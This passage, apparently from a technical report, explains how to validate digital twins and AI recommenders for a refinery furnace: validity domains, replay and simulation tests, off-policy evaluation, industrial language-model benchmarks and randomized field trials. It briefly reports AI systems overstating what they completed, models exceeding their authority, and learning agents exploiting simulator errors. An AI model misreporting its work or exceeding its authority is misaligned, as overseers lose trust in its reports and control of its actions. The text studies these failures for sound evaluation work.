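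Physical structure therefore helps only if the model includes every process that matters under the new conditions. NASA gives the example of a model that treats air as a perfect gas. This works for many aircraft flying below or slightly above the speed of sound, but it can fail when a spacecraft enters a planet's atmosphere, where the gas becomes too hot to behave as a perfect gas. Crater also used physical quantities such as density, speed and strength, but its exponents and constant were no guarantee that it would be accurate for foam of that size.

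Hybrid models need the same caution. If a learned component estimates the heat each tube receives, that estimate can be wrong at 120 t/h even though the equations around it are correct. The output may look more trustworthy than it is because it still satisfies the heat balance.

### Turning limits into rules

NASA uses five statements to trace a model from its original purpose to its actual use. The right-hand column shows how a refinery might apply them.

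| Statement | Meaning | The furnace twin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose expected at the start | Propose fuel setpoints to an operator at 80 to 110 t/h |
| Permissible use | What the developers formally allow after testing | The same, but only up to 100 t/h when the coke is thicker than 3 mm |
| Proposed use | What somebody now wants to do | Propose a fuel setpoint at 120 t/h |
| Accepted use | What an assessment finds the model sufficient for | Nothing above 110 t/h |
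| Actual use | What people used the model for | The feed rates and proposals in the operating log |

The intended and permissible uses differ because testing may not cover everything the developers planned. In this example, the plant always slows the furnace when the coke gets thick, so it has no measurements with both thick coke and a high feed rate. A refinery that kept only the original statement of intended use would miss this gap.

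Before anyone runs the model for a new purpose, NASA wants an assessment that compares the proposed use with the permissible use. The assessment covers the type of use, the model's assumptions, its parameter limits, and the required accuracy of its results. If the two uses don't match, the project has to narrow the proposed use or knowingly accept the risk of going beyond what the model can do.

People may have good reasons to run a model outside its limits, such as planning a test, but NASA then requires a warning, called a placard, on the result. The accompanying report must also list problems such as violated assumptions, exceeded limits and error messages, and NASA's template includes the reason for going ahead despite each one. For the furnace, the placard might read: "Feed rate 120 t/h. Highest rate compared with measurements: 110 t/h. Not for setting fuel."

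A warning like this would have helped Columbia's managers only if it had reached them. A plant should therefore store the warning in the same record as the number, so that a report or a second program can't easily copy one without the other. In closed-loop operation there may be nobody to read the warning, so the software has to block the proposal.

According to NASA's handbook, a fast substitute for a detailed simulation takes on all the simulation's assumptions and limits and adds some of its own. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can therefore easily miss conditions in which the simulation was never checked against reality. Suppose developers train a learned furnace model on simulated feed rates from 60 to 130 t/h, but engineers have compared the simulation with the real furnace only from 80 to 110 t/h. A detector based on the training data will treat 120 t/h as familiar. It should instead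 be based on the 80 to 110 t/h range.

The handbook also warns that a machine-learning substitute can fit its validation data too closely and do badly on other inputs, and that a network can be too simple to represent the real system's responses. Knowing the range of the training data therefore isn't enough to establish where such a model works.

A validity frame records all of this in a form that software can check. It is kept with the model and lists the conditions under which the model is valid for a given use, with the evidence for them. For the furnace, it might contain the following.

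| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Predicted quantity | Peak tube-metal temperature after a change in fuel |
| Required accuracy | Underestimates of at most 12 °C |
| Ranges | Feed of 80 to 110 t/h, coke of 0 to 4 mm |
| Combinations | No more than 100 t/h with over 3 mm of coke, and a Mahalanobis distance of at most 3.0 for fuel and feed |
| Assumptions | All burners working normally, and an oil already included in the tests |
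| Evidence | Model version, and the dates and results of the comparisons |
| If a check fails | Make no proposal and show the reason |

The software should check both the furnace's present state and the state it would reach after the proposed change, since the change can take the furnace outside the domain. It is also better to give the optimiser the domain's limits than to check only its final answer. Otherwise, the operator may get a series of refusals instead of the best setting within the domain.

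A person has to check some of the model's assumptions. For example, the plant may have no sensor that shows whether a burner's flame has the right shape, so an operator has to inspect the flame and record the result. If the inspection is overdue, the software should treat the assumption as unconfirmed and withhold its advice. Gradual changes in the plant can also make old comparisons with the model irrelevant, so the evidence needs an expiry date.

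Stricter limits catch more cases where the model may not apply, but they also reject more normal records. If a check passes 99% of normal records and the system makes one proposal an hour, it will wrongly withhold advice about seven times a month. Operators may tolerate that, but if the check rejected 10% of normal records, they would probably ask for a way to switch it off. The plant therefore has to plan for refusals. On the furnace, the fuel controller keeps its present setpoint, the screen shows the reason, and the operator follows the normal manual procedure. The screen must not show an old proposal as if it were current.

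### The request for 120 t/h

When the manager asks for 120 t/h, the furnace twin fails the first range check and makes no proposal. The physical calculation is still useful for planning. With 3 mm of coke, it gives a peak of 639 °C, which exceeds the plant's 635 °C limit for optimiser proposals, and longer flames could raise the peak to 659 °C. Running at 120 t/h in this condition would therefore be a poor way to test the twin.

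With clean tubes, the same calculation gives 603 °C, or 616 °C if a tube receives 20% more heat than expected. Both are well below 650 °C, so if the refinery needs the extra production, its engineers could collect new measurements soon after the next cleaning. They would raise the feed rate in small steps under manual control, watch the flames, and measure the tubes with an infrared camera at each step before going further.

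NASA accepts that new operating data can justify extending a model's domain if they confirm its predictions beyond the old limits. But measurements on clean tubes would extend the furnace twin's domain only for clean tubes. Once coke builds up again, 120 t/h with coked tubes would be a new combination, and the software should again withhold its advice until engineers have measurements for it.

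## Tests off the plant and silent running beside it

A twin that predicts well within its domain can still fail as part of a recommender, because the complete system must also read live data, choose an action and pass it on in time. Engineers therefore test the system in stages, as official guidance recommends. They begin with old records, where a mistake does no harm, and connect it to the real furnace only later.

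### Replaying old records

In a replay test, engineers feed the plant's records to the recommender in the order the data arrived and store its proposals. Replay shows whether the software crashes on a missing value, mistakes kilograms for tonnes, or keeps proposing changes while a thermocouple is stuck at one reading. It also shows how the software handles start-ups and shutdowns, if nobody has removed them from the records as unusual.

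As in validation, the software must not receive a laboratory result earlier than the plant did. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a study of language models that interpret a plant's data, limited every data tool to data up to the time of the task. Some archives store only the time of the measurement, so the engineers have to add realistic delays themselves.

In a replay, the recorded furnace data doesn't change in response to the recommender's proposals. Suppose the recommender proposes 5% more fuel at 10:00, but the operator left the fuel unchanged that day. At 10:20 the record still shows oil that is too cool, so the recommender proposes more fuel again. The replay can't show whether the first increase would have heated the oil enough or would have overheated a tube.

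### Simulation, and why it can go in circles

In a simulation, a model of the furnace responds to each change, which can reveal bad timing. If the furnace takes 20 minutes to settle and the recommender acts every five minutes, it may add fuel four times before the first addition has had its full effect. Engineers can also simulate events too rare or dangerous to provoke, such as a burner failing during a cold start while a thermocouple reads low.

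A simulation can't reveal a fault in its own physics. This is a serious problem when developers test a recommender on the simulator they used to train or tune it. *Digital Twin Validation* (Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that, like Yokogawa's at Fadhili, trains a learning agent on a model instead of the real machine. The agent can therefore learn the model's errors.

Suppose the furnace simulator gives every tube the same heat, and the recommender has learned to run at a peak metal temperature of 635 °C, which is 97 °C hotter than the oil at 538 °C. In the simulator, it can run for 10,000 hours without exceeding 650 °C. But if one tube in the real furnace gets 20% more heat, its metal is about 116 °C hotter than the oil and reaches 654 °C. Another 10,000 simulated hours would not reveal this problem, because every hour contains the same error. Training may even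 have made the problem worse, since a learning agent can exploit a simulator's errors just as an optimiser does.

Testing on a second simulator, built by other people from other data, is better, and so is varying the heat to each tube by more than the developers did in training. Both tests can still miss an error that the two simulators share, for example because their builders used the same textbook formula. Wild and colleagues warn that comparing a model's output with the real system's is a valid test only if the inputs to the two match closely enough.

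### Real controllers and acceptance tests

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control hardware to a simulated furnace that produces its signals in real time. It can reveal faults in how the controller reads those signals. Many instruments send a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), which the controller converts into a measurement. A temperature transmitter that covers 0 to 1,000 °C sends about 14 mA at 628 °C. If the controller is set up for 0 to 800 °C, it converts this current to about 502 °C, and the tube appears almost 150 °C below its limit. A replay would miss this error if the archive holds temperatures that an older controller converted correctly.

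Engineers can also unplug the network cable, restart the recommender halfway through a change, or delay its messages by a minute. The fuel controller should keep a safe setpoint each time, and an old proposal should expire. Since the furnace is still simulated, these tests can't reveal a sticking valve or a badly mounted thermocouple.

In a factory acceptance test, the customer watches the supplier run through an agreed list of checks before delivery. This is a good time to find missing functions, wrong units on a screen, or limits that a user can change without permission. The site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation, with the plant's own instruments and network. It can reveal two thermocouples connected the wrong way round, or a server clock that is three minutes off, which makes the software pair new fuel flows with old temperatures.

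Passing both tests means the supplier has delivered and installed what the contract specified. If the contract doesn't specify how good the advice must be, the tests won't show how good it is. They also typically take days rather than months, so they may not include thick coke or a real start-up.

### What silent running can show

The plant can then run the system silently on live data, while nobody acts on its output. The operators shouldn't see the proposals, because they might follow some of them. Silent running exposes the system to real network failures, sensor faults and weather, in combinations that nobody thought to simulate. But an uneventful month may not include a shutdown. How long the system has to run without a failure is a question about operating history.

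Silent running is a strong test of predictions, because the system stores each one before the outcome. But the prediction has to be for what the operator did. Suppose the recommender proposes 5% more fuel, for which the twin predicts a peak of 635 °C. The operator adds 2%, and the peak settles at 631 °C. The 4 °C difference isn't an error in the twin. To test the twin, the software has to calculate a second prediction for the 2% increase, using only the data available when the operator made the change.

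The evidence about advice is much weaker. Suppose the plant stores 1,000 proposals, including proposals to leave the fuel alone. In 900 cases the operator happens to do what the system proposed, and the result is good in 891 of them, or 99%. In the other 100 cases the operator does something else, so the result of following the proposal is unknown. If operators had followed all 1,000 proposals, the share of good results could have been anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%.

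The 100 disagreements are the only cases in which the system would have changed anything, so any value or harm it adds has to come from them. Suppose that following the system in one of these cases saves €2,000 if the proposal is good and costs €50,000 if it is bad. The plant then gains €44,000 if three of the 100 proposals are bad, but loses €8,000 if four are. Silent running doesn't show whether the number of bad proposals is closer to three or four.

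The 99% is a poor guide to the missing results, because operators and software probably agree most often when the decision is easy. A program that copied the operators would match all 1,000 actions and be useless. The 900 results also come from a furnace that the operators controlled throughout. If the recommender had controlled it and run the tubes a little hotter, coke might have formed faster, and after a few weeks the furnace would have been in a different condition.

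Engineers can still learn something from the 100 cases by asking experienced operators to compare the two actions without telling them which one came from the software. This should expose absurd proposals, but it can't settle cases in which the software might be right and the operators wrong. Using the twin to calculate the missing results would repeat the circular test, since the recommender used the same twin to choose the actions.

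### Off-policy evaluation

In statistics, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. Here the old policy is whatever the operators do. According to *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), most methods either reweight the recorded outcomes or use a model to fill in the missing ones.

The basic reweighting formula is

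estimated value = (1/n) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × outcome

where n is the number of records. For each record, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies would choose the recorded action in those conditions. Suppose the furnace was in similar conditions 100 times. The operators added fuel 20 times and left it alone 80 times, while the recommender would always add fuel. Each of the 20 records gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get zero. If 18 of the 20 turned out well, the estimate is 18 × 5/100, or 90%.

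This assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the operators' choice and the result. If the operators added fuel only after checking that the flames looked healthy, and nobody recorded the check, 90% is probably too high for a recommender that adds fuel every time.

The method also needs overlap, meaning the operators must have had some chance of taking each action the recommender would choose in the same conditions. If they had added fuel only once in the 100 cases, the estimate would depend on a single record with a weight of 100, and would be either 0% or 100%. If they had never added fuel, every weight would be zero and the formula would give 0%, whatever the extra fuel would have done.

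*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes a low effective sample size as an established warning sign of weak overlap. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. When 20 of the 100 records have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 0, it is 100²/500 = 20, so the 100 records provide only about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones.

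The effective sample size can be high even when overlap is completely missing. Suppose the operators in the 1,000-proposal example always follow a fixed procedure. The 900 matching records then have a weight of 1 and the other 100 a weight of zero, which gives an effective sample size of 900. The formula estimates 89.1% good results, as if all the untested proposals would fail. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n and gives 99%, as if the untested proposals would do as well as the rest. Neither figure contains any information about those 100 proposals, and collecting ten times as many records under the same procedure wouldn't help.

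Several methods try to get round the problem, each at a price:

- The plant can limit the evaluation to conditions where overlap exists. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that such trimming typically changes the population under study. For the furnace, it would mean evaluating the 900 agreements again.
- A model can fill in the missing outcomes, but *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* describes the assumption that it extrapolates accurately as "strong and unverifiable".
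- The same paper uses assumptions about smoothness to calculate a range instead of one value. If adding 3% fuel gave a peak of 632 °C, and engineers are sure that each further percent adds at most 3 °C, then adding 5% gives at most 638 °C. The range is only as good as the 3 °C limit.
- Records from elsewhere may include the missing action. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) develops methods for this. A refinery could use data from a sister furnace, if the two are similar enough.

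Operators could also create overlap deliberately by varying their actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that if the policy to be evaluated isn't known in advance, every action must have a chance of being chosen, including undesirable ones. A website can do this by showing some visitors a dull article, but a refinery can't choose fuel flows at random, so it needs live experiments within safe limits.

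### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to read work orders, call analysis software and propose repairs. Operators can ask such a system almost anything, so testing every input is hard. Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

For *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with reliability engineers to write 141 tasks about cooling equipment in data centres. The system can draw on 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The correct response is that the data don't allow a forecast, because the chiller was switched off. Another language model compares each response with an expert's description of what it should contain. The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data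 Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides 39 tools for jobs such as estimating a machine's remaining life, and tests whether a model picks the right ones and uses them in the right order. NextUnit-Bench, from *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026), gives a language model two hours to write a prediction program, then runs the program on machines or operating conditions that the researchers held back.

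| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | 141 tasks on chillers and air-handling units | 66% completed, by Llama 4 Maverick |
| PHMForge | 99 tasks on eight classes of equipment | 80.8% solved, by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| NextUnit-Bench | 24 datasets, from bearings to oil wells | 43% of a simple baseline's error removed, by GPT-6 Astra |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared. The first two also come from models their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may well do better.

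The types of failure are perhaps more useful to a plant than the scores. An automated analysis of 881 recorded AssetOpsBench runs found 122 cases in which the system overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for about 10% of the failures. When the researchers let the system's components ask questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. In PHMForge, most failures came from correct tool calls in the wrong order. One smaller model cut off long lists of numbers when passing them to a tool and solved none of the remaining-life tasks in that setup.

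A plant should therefore make the tools fail on purpose, for instance by having them return an empty table or last week's data. The system ought to report the problem. If it proposes a repair anyway, its fluent explanation could hide that it lacked current data.

### Repeated runs and changed wording

A language model may give different answers to the same question. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it succeeds three times in a row only 73% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran business tasks 20 times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model solved 91% of the tasks at least once but only 31% every time. Those tasks weren't industrial, but the gap shows that a model can succeed once at a task it doesn't complete reliably.

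Averages over many tasks can also hide variation between runs. On NextUnit-Bench, repeating the whole test changed no leading model's average by more than 1.2 points, yet two runs of the same model could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. For a plant with one type of machine, the variation on a single dataset is the more relevant figure.

Developers can reduce this variation by giving the model less freedom. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant that originally planned each search of the plant's control logic from scratch. After the developers replaced this planning with a fixed set of operations, repeated searches in a controlled test returned identical results.

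The wording of the questions also affects test results. With its tools, Claude Opus 4.6 solved PHMForge's battery tasks in 91.7% of runs when the questions followed a formal protocol, but in 80.6% when they were worded more like an operator's. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes further tests, such as renaming "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06" or adding irrelevant details. A system that has really solved the task should do equally well after such changes, but the paper reports no results from these tests.

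### From a benchmark to a particular site

Changing the equipment can affect results more than changing the wording. In PHMForge, the completion rate was 84.1% on familiar types of task but 42.7% when the system had to transfer from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. AssetOpsBench reports a completion rate of 26.7% on an additional set of 15 compressor tasks, although the same approach was almost perfect on 42 tasks from a live deployment.

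Rankings may not carry over either. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared entrants' scores on 11 public tasks with their scores on 11 hidden tasks about other types of equipment. For the 13 entries in one part of the competition, the rank correlation was −0.13, and the public leader's score fell from 73% to 45%. Thirteen entries are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that the public scores gave no information about the hidden ones, since *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to +0.45. But a buyer who picked a product from the public ranking would have had no good reason to expect it to win on the hidden tasks.

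The tools at the site may also differ from those in the benchmark. When the PHMForge researchers took away the specialised tools, the completion rate fell from 80.8% to 25%. They had also revised or removed any task the tools couldn't solve, so the benchmark barely tests whether a system detects that it lacks a suitable tool. For remaining life and fault types, the reference answers come from the same algorithms the tools use. If an algorithm is wrong for a certain machine, a system that relies on it still gets full marks, much as the furnace recommender did on its own simulator.

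A correct diagnosis can also lead to an unacceptable action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but then relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds its authority. The method checks the proposed action against a profile of the plant, and an action that fails any mandatory check gets no overall score, however good the diagnosis was. Holding or escalating can count as the right response. The profile is still a human judgement about one plant, and Misra and colleagues state that no score amounts to site acceptance.

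Evidence from real sites is still limited. The assistant for control logic is installed at two gas power plants, but the paper's field example is a replay of one past incident. Site policies prevent the plants from sending usage data to a central service, so the developers don't report measurements of any change in operators' response times or the plants' availability.

A refinery can apply the same test methods to its own past incidents. For each one, it can cut off the data at the moment of decision and ask the system, in the words its operators use, what to do. The set should include start-ups, failed sensors and cases where the right answer is to wait. Engineers should run each case several times with the site's own tools and count a single dangerous proposal as a failure, even if the other runs were fine.

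## Trials in which the recommendations are followed

Silent running doesn't show what would have happened if operators had followed the software's advice when they disagreed with it. To find out how useful the advice is, operators have to follow some of it and measure the results, which takes time and carries some risk. Such a trial is needed even when the model's predictions are accurate, because a model can predict the plant's present performance perfectly and still give bad advice.

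### An exact prediction and a bad recommendation

Suppose a plant has a single setting, u, and its true profit is 10u − u². Nobody at the plant knows this formula. The plant runs at u = 4 and earns 24. The engineers' model gives the profit as

24 − (u − 4) − (u − 4)²

which is exactly right at u = 4. The model's maximum is at u = 3.5, so the optimiser recommends 3.5 and predicts a profit of 24.25. The plant follows the advice and its profit falls to 22.75. It should have moved the other way, since the true maximum is 25, at u = 5.

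The model predicts the correct profit at the present setting but the wrong slope, which is the rate at which profit changes with u. At u = 4, the true slope is +2 and the model's is −1. Engineers can't detect this error by comparing predicted and measured profit at the present setting, however often they do it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case from real equipment. A team from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, trained neural networks to predict the energy use of plants that chill water for large buildings. The early training data came from a rule-based controller that hardly ever changed many of its settings, so the networks often predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. Their prediction error was still small,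 but they were useless for choosing a setting.

The team found the fault by changing one setting in the model while keeping everything else fixed. For example, it moved a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F (about 0.3 °C), or went from two chillers to one. It then compared the predicted change in energy use with what specialists and past data suggested. A score averaged over a few dozen relationships like these became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model, and the team accepted a larger prediction error to improve this score. To teach the networks the effect of the pumps, it even discarded the old controller's records, although they outnumbered its own by about ten to one.

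A refinery can run the same check on its furnace twin before any live trial. At a constant feed rate, more fuel should raise the predicted peak temperature by a plausible amount. The check will expose a twin whose predictions don't respond to fuel, but it can't establish how much fuel actually changes the temperature more accurately than the engineers already know it.

### Correcting the slope

Real-time optimisation recalculates a plant's best settings from current measurements. Traditionally, engineers adjust the model's constants to fit the latest data, calculate new settings, apply them, and repeat the process every few hours or days. This doesn't necessarily correct bad advice. Suppose the engineers in the example can adjust only the constant 24. Once the plant is at 3.5, they lower the constant to 22.5 so that the model fits the measured profit. The model still recommends 3.5, so the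 plant stays there indefinitely and makes less profit than it did at the start.

Forbes and Marlin proposed a criterion for whether a model is adequate for optimisation. As Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) explain in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, the procedure must be able to settle at the plant's true optimum, so if the plant is already there, the software has to recommend staying. The model in the example fails because it would move the plant from 5 to 3.5, whatever the value of its constant. Engineers find this criterion hard to check for the traditional method, partly because they don't know where the true optimum is.

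The same failure occurs in a more realistic setting, a standard test problem called the Williams-Otto reactor. The simulated plant has three chemical reactions, but the model has only two, with adjustable rates. According to *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, the adjusted model fits the concentrations very well, yet the traditional method doesn't reach the plant's optimum. All six versions of the alternative, modifier adaptation, reach it.

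Modifier adaptation leaves the model's constants alone and adds a correction for the slope:

corrected model = model + (measured slope − model slope) × (u − present u)

In the example, the correction is 3(u − 4). The corrected model is 24 + 2(u − 4) − (u − 4)². Its maximum is at u = 5, the true optimum, so it now recommends the right setting even though it is still wrong about the plant in general.

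Engineers can correct the level and slope of a constraint in the same way. In the earlier example, 5% more fuel raised the furnace's peak by 14 °C instead of the predicted 7 °C. With the slope corrected, an optimiser starting at 628 °C adds only 2.5% more fuel, which takes the peak to the plant's 635 °C limit for proposals.

The profit example needs only one step because the model has the right curvature. With half that curvature, the corrected model would send the plant from 4 to 6 and back indefinitely. Moving half the recommended distance would take it straight to 5. Marchetti and colleagues recommend this kind of damping, which also makes the procedure less sensitive to noise. Their main guarantee for the method is that any point the settings converge to meets the basic mathematical conditions for an optimum of the real plant. It doesn't ensure that the settings will converge or that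 the plant will stay within its limits on the way.

### What it costs to measure a slope

No instrument measures a slope directly, so the usual method is to change one setting, wait for the plant to settle, and divide the change in the result by the change in the setting. A plant with 13 adjustable valves, the number the ENEOS system at Kawasaki controls, would need at least 13 such changes for one set of slopes. If each took two hours, the measurements would take 26 hours, during which the feed or the weather might well change.

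Noise makes it harder to choose the size of each change. Suppose each profit measurement in the example can be wrong by up to 0.1 either way, about 0.4% of the profit. If u changes by h, the curvature of the profit makes the measured slope wrong by h, and noise can add an error of up to 0.2/h.

| Change in u | Error from curvature | Largest error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
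| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The true slope is 2, but with a change of 0.1, noise alone could hide it completely. Even the best change in the table leaves a possible error of almost half the slope unless the engineers average many measurements.

Engineers can spend less time testing how a plant responds to changes in its settings if they reuse data from past operating points, though these may come from different feed or weather. They can also test only the few combinations of changes that matter most. If a plant has several identical units, they can change a different setting on each one at the same time. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) represents the difference between model and plant with a Gaussian process, so that every past measurement contributes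 to the correction. The paper tests this method on numerical examples, not on a working plant.

Modifier adaptation had seen little industrial use when Marchetti and colleagues reviewed it. Five of the applications they found involved real equipment, and only one of those was at industrial scale. Real-time optimisation as a whole has a longer record. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues say that nobody disputes its business benefits in oil, gas and chemicals, but its use has remained fairly low, partly because companies need highly qualified engineers to maintain it.

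### Small steps with stopping rules

Since even a corrected model can be wrong, the first live changes should be small enough to do no harm if the advice is bad. The plant might change the furnace's fuel by at most 1% at a time, starting from a peak metal temperature of 635 °C or lower. If the engineers are sure that 1% of fuel adds no more than 3 °C, the first step can't take the metal above 638 °C. The engineers then wait 40 minutes, twice the furnace's settling time, and measure the peak with an infrared camera before allowing another step.

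Optimisation methods called trust-region methods include a rule for what to do next:

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the ratio is near 1, the plant keeps the change and may allow a larger one next time. If it is low, the plant reverses the change and allows only smaller ones. In the profit example, the model predicted a gain of 0.25 and the plant lost 1.25, so the ratio is −5 and the plant would return to u = 4. The rule can reject a bad change only after the plant has tried it, so the limit on the first step has to come from somewhere other than the model.

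The plant should write its stopping rules before the trial. For the furnace, these might end the trial if the peak exceeds 640 °C, if the infrared camera fails, or if two changes in a row raise the temperature by more than twice the prediction. Because the twin predicts a rise of only 1.4 °C for a 1% increase in fuel, camera noise of 1 °C could easily trigger the last rule or hide a real problem. Engineers can repeat each measurement several times, and take larger steps once the small ones have gone well.

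A trial like this tests the direction and approximate size of the effects, but it doesn't measure an average saving. A few dozen careful steps provide very little evidence about rare failures.

### Designs for measuring a saving

The simplest way to measure a saving is to compare fuel use before and after the plant starts following the advice. Evonik's 6% reduction in steam after it introduced its dashboard was measured this way. But anything else that changed at the same time also affects the result. If the refinery introduces its recommender just after cleaning the furnace, the clean tubes will save fuel on their own. Managers may also buy the software after an unusually bad quarter, in which case the next quarter would probably have been better anyway.

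A second furnace that doesn't follow the advice makes the comparison more convincing. If its fuel use falls by 2% while the first furnace's falls by 3%, only the remaining percentage point or so might be due to the recommender. This assumes that fuel use would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both furnaces.

A plant can compare the AI's advice with the old procedure on a single furnace by alternating between them, for example by switching every day. Because a week has an odd number of days, daily switching tests each method once on each day of the week every fortnight. The engineers exclude data from the first hours after each switch, when the furnace is still responding to the previous method. A fixed schedule can still bias the comparison if it coincides with another pattern. For example, if a refinery receives lighter oil every other day, one method will always get the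 easier feed.

In a trial with randomised blocks, the engineers group the days into pairs and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair uses the software's advice, so nobody can give the software the easier days, even unintentionally. The engineers also have to count every day under the method the coin chose, including days when the operators rejected a proposal or the software handed back control. Dropping those days may remove the hardest ones from the software's record while leaving equally hard ones in the operators' record.

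Switching daily between the recommender and the operators can't measure slow effects. If the recommender runs the tubes hotter and coke builds up faster, the extra coke is still there on the operators' days. Fuel use then rises under both methods, so comparing them doesn't reveal the increase. To measure the effect on coke, the plant would have to keep to one method for each complete run between cleanings. With two runs a year, that would take several years on a single furnace.

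### How many days it takes

Suppose the advice saves 1% of the fuel, while daily fuel use varies with a standard deviation of 4% for other reasons. The engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the saving. They also accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If the days are independent, the number of days needed for each method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4% / 1%)² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false result and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The whole trial takes about 502 days. Detecting a 3% saving would take only about 28 days for each method, because the number of days needed is inversely proportional to the square of the saving.

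Pairing shortens the trial because neighbouring days tend to have similar weather and feed, so their effects largely cancel when the engineers subtract one day's fuel use from the other's. If r is the correlation between fuel use on the two days in a pair, the engineers need about 251 × (1 − r) pairs. Correcting each day's fuel use for weather and feed also helps by reducing the unexplained variation.

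| Design | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Independent days, 4% variation | 502 days |
| Pairs of days with a correlation of 0.5 | 251 days |
| Independent days, corrected so that only 2% variation remains | 126 days |
| Pairs of days with a correlation of 0.8 | 100 days |

Similarity between neighboring days makes a paired trial more informative, but it makes a trial with long blocks less so. If the plant alternates whole months, thirty similar days provide much less information than thirty independent ones, and the 502 days may be far too few.

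Even a trial that detects the saving may measure it imprecisely. With 251 days for each method, a measured saving of 1% has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.7%. If the software's annual fee equals 0.5% of the fuel bill, the plant's managers can't be confident that the software pays for itself.

The engineers must also not end the trial as soon as the result looks good. If they run the usual 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first success, the chance of a false success rises to about 19%. They should set the end date in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Separate rules for stopping because of harm should apply at any time.

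### From cooling advice to control

In 2016, DeepMind announced that machine-learning recommendations to the operators of Google's data centres had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Its example was a day on which engineers switched the recommendations on and off. In 2018, it announced that a newer system was controlling the cooling of several data centres directly, with average savings of about 30%. The local control system checked each action against the operators' limits, and the operators could take back control at any time.

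Both percentages are the developer's own claims. An effect that appears when the software is switched on and disappears when it is switched off is good evidence of causation, but one day can't establish an average for the year. Public documentation is also limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, without a public primary source establishing this. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind, describe their algorithm as similar to Google's.

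Luo and colleagues describe their trials at two other sites in much more detail. One was a university plant that cools several buildings. The other plant served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the software scored up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded those that it predicted would break a constraint, then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried other settings to learn from them. The software had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flows, and the building's own control system could modify an unsafe action. If no safe action was available, the old controller took over.

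Each trial lasted three months. The software and the old controller alternated daily, and the team excluded the two hours after each switch. It then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software cut energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex, and it met most constraints about as often as the old controller.

Savings this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Alternating the two methods for three months gives each about 45 days. Even if daily energy use still varied by 10% after correcting for weather and load, the 95% interval would be only about four percentage points either side of the estimate. Engineers had also tuned the old controller before the trial, so a typical building might save more.

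These percentage savings may not carry over to other seasons or buildings. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the software saved less when it was hot and the load was high, so it might save less over a full summer. The system also retrained every day during the trials, while the team fixed software faults and relaxed some constraints. The saving in one trial grew over time, but the team couldn't tell whether this came from learning, the fixes or cooler weather. Engineers worked on the system constantly, so a building that buys the software without that support may not get the same savings.

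All of this comes from the developers' own report, and Trane supplied both the old controller and some of the researchers. Still, the design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, and the developers are unusually open about what went wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses the work as its example of commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

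### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

In early 2022, Yokogawa's learning controller ran a distillation column at a plant of the Japanese chemical company JSR for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the task. The two companies announced that the controller had kept the product within specification and the liquid at suitable levels.

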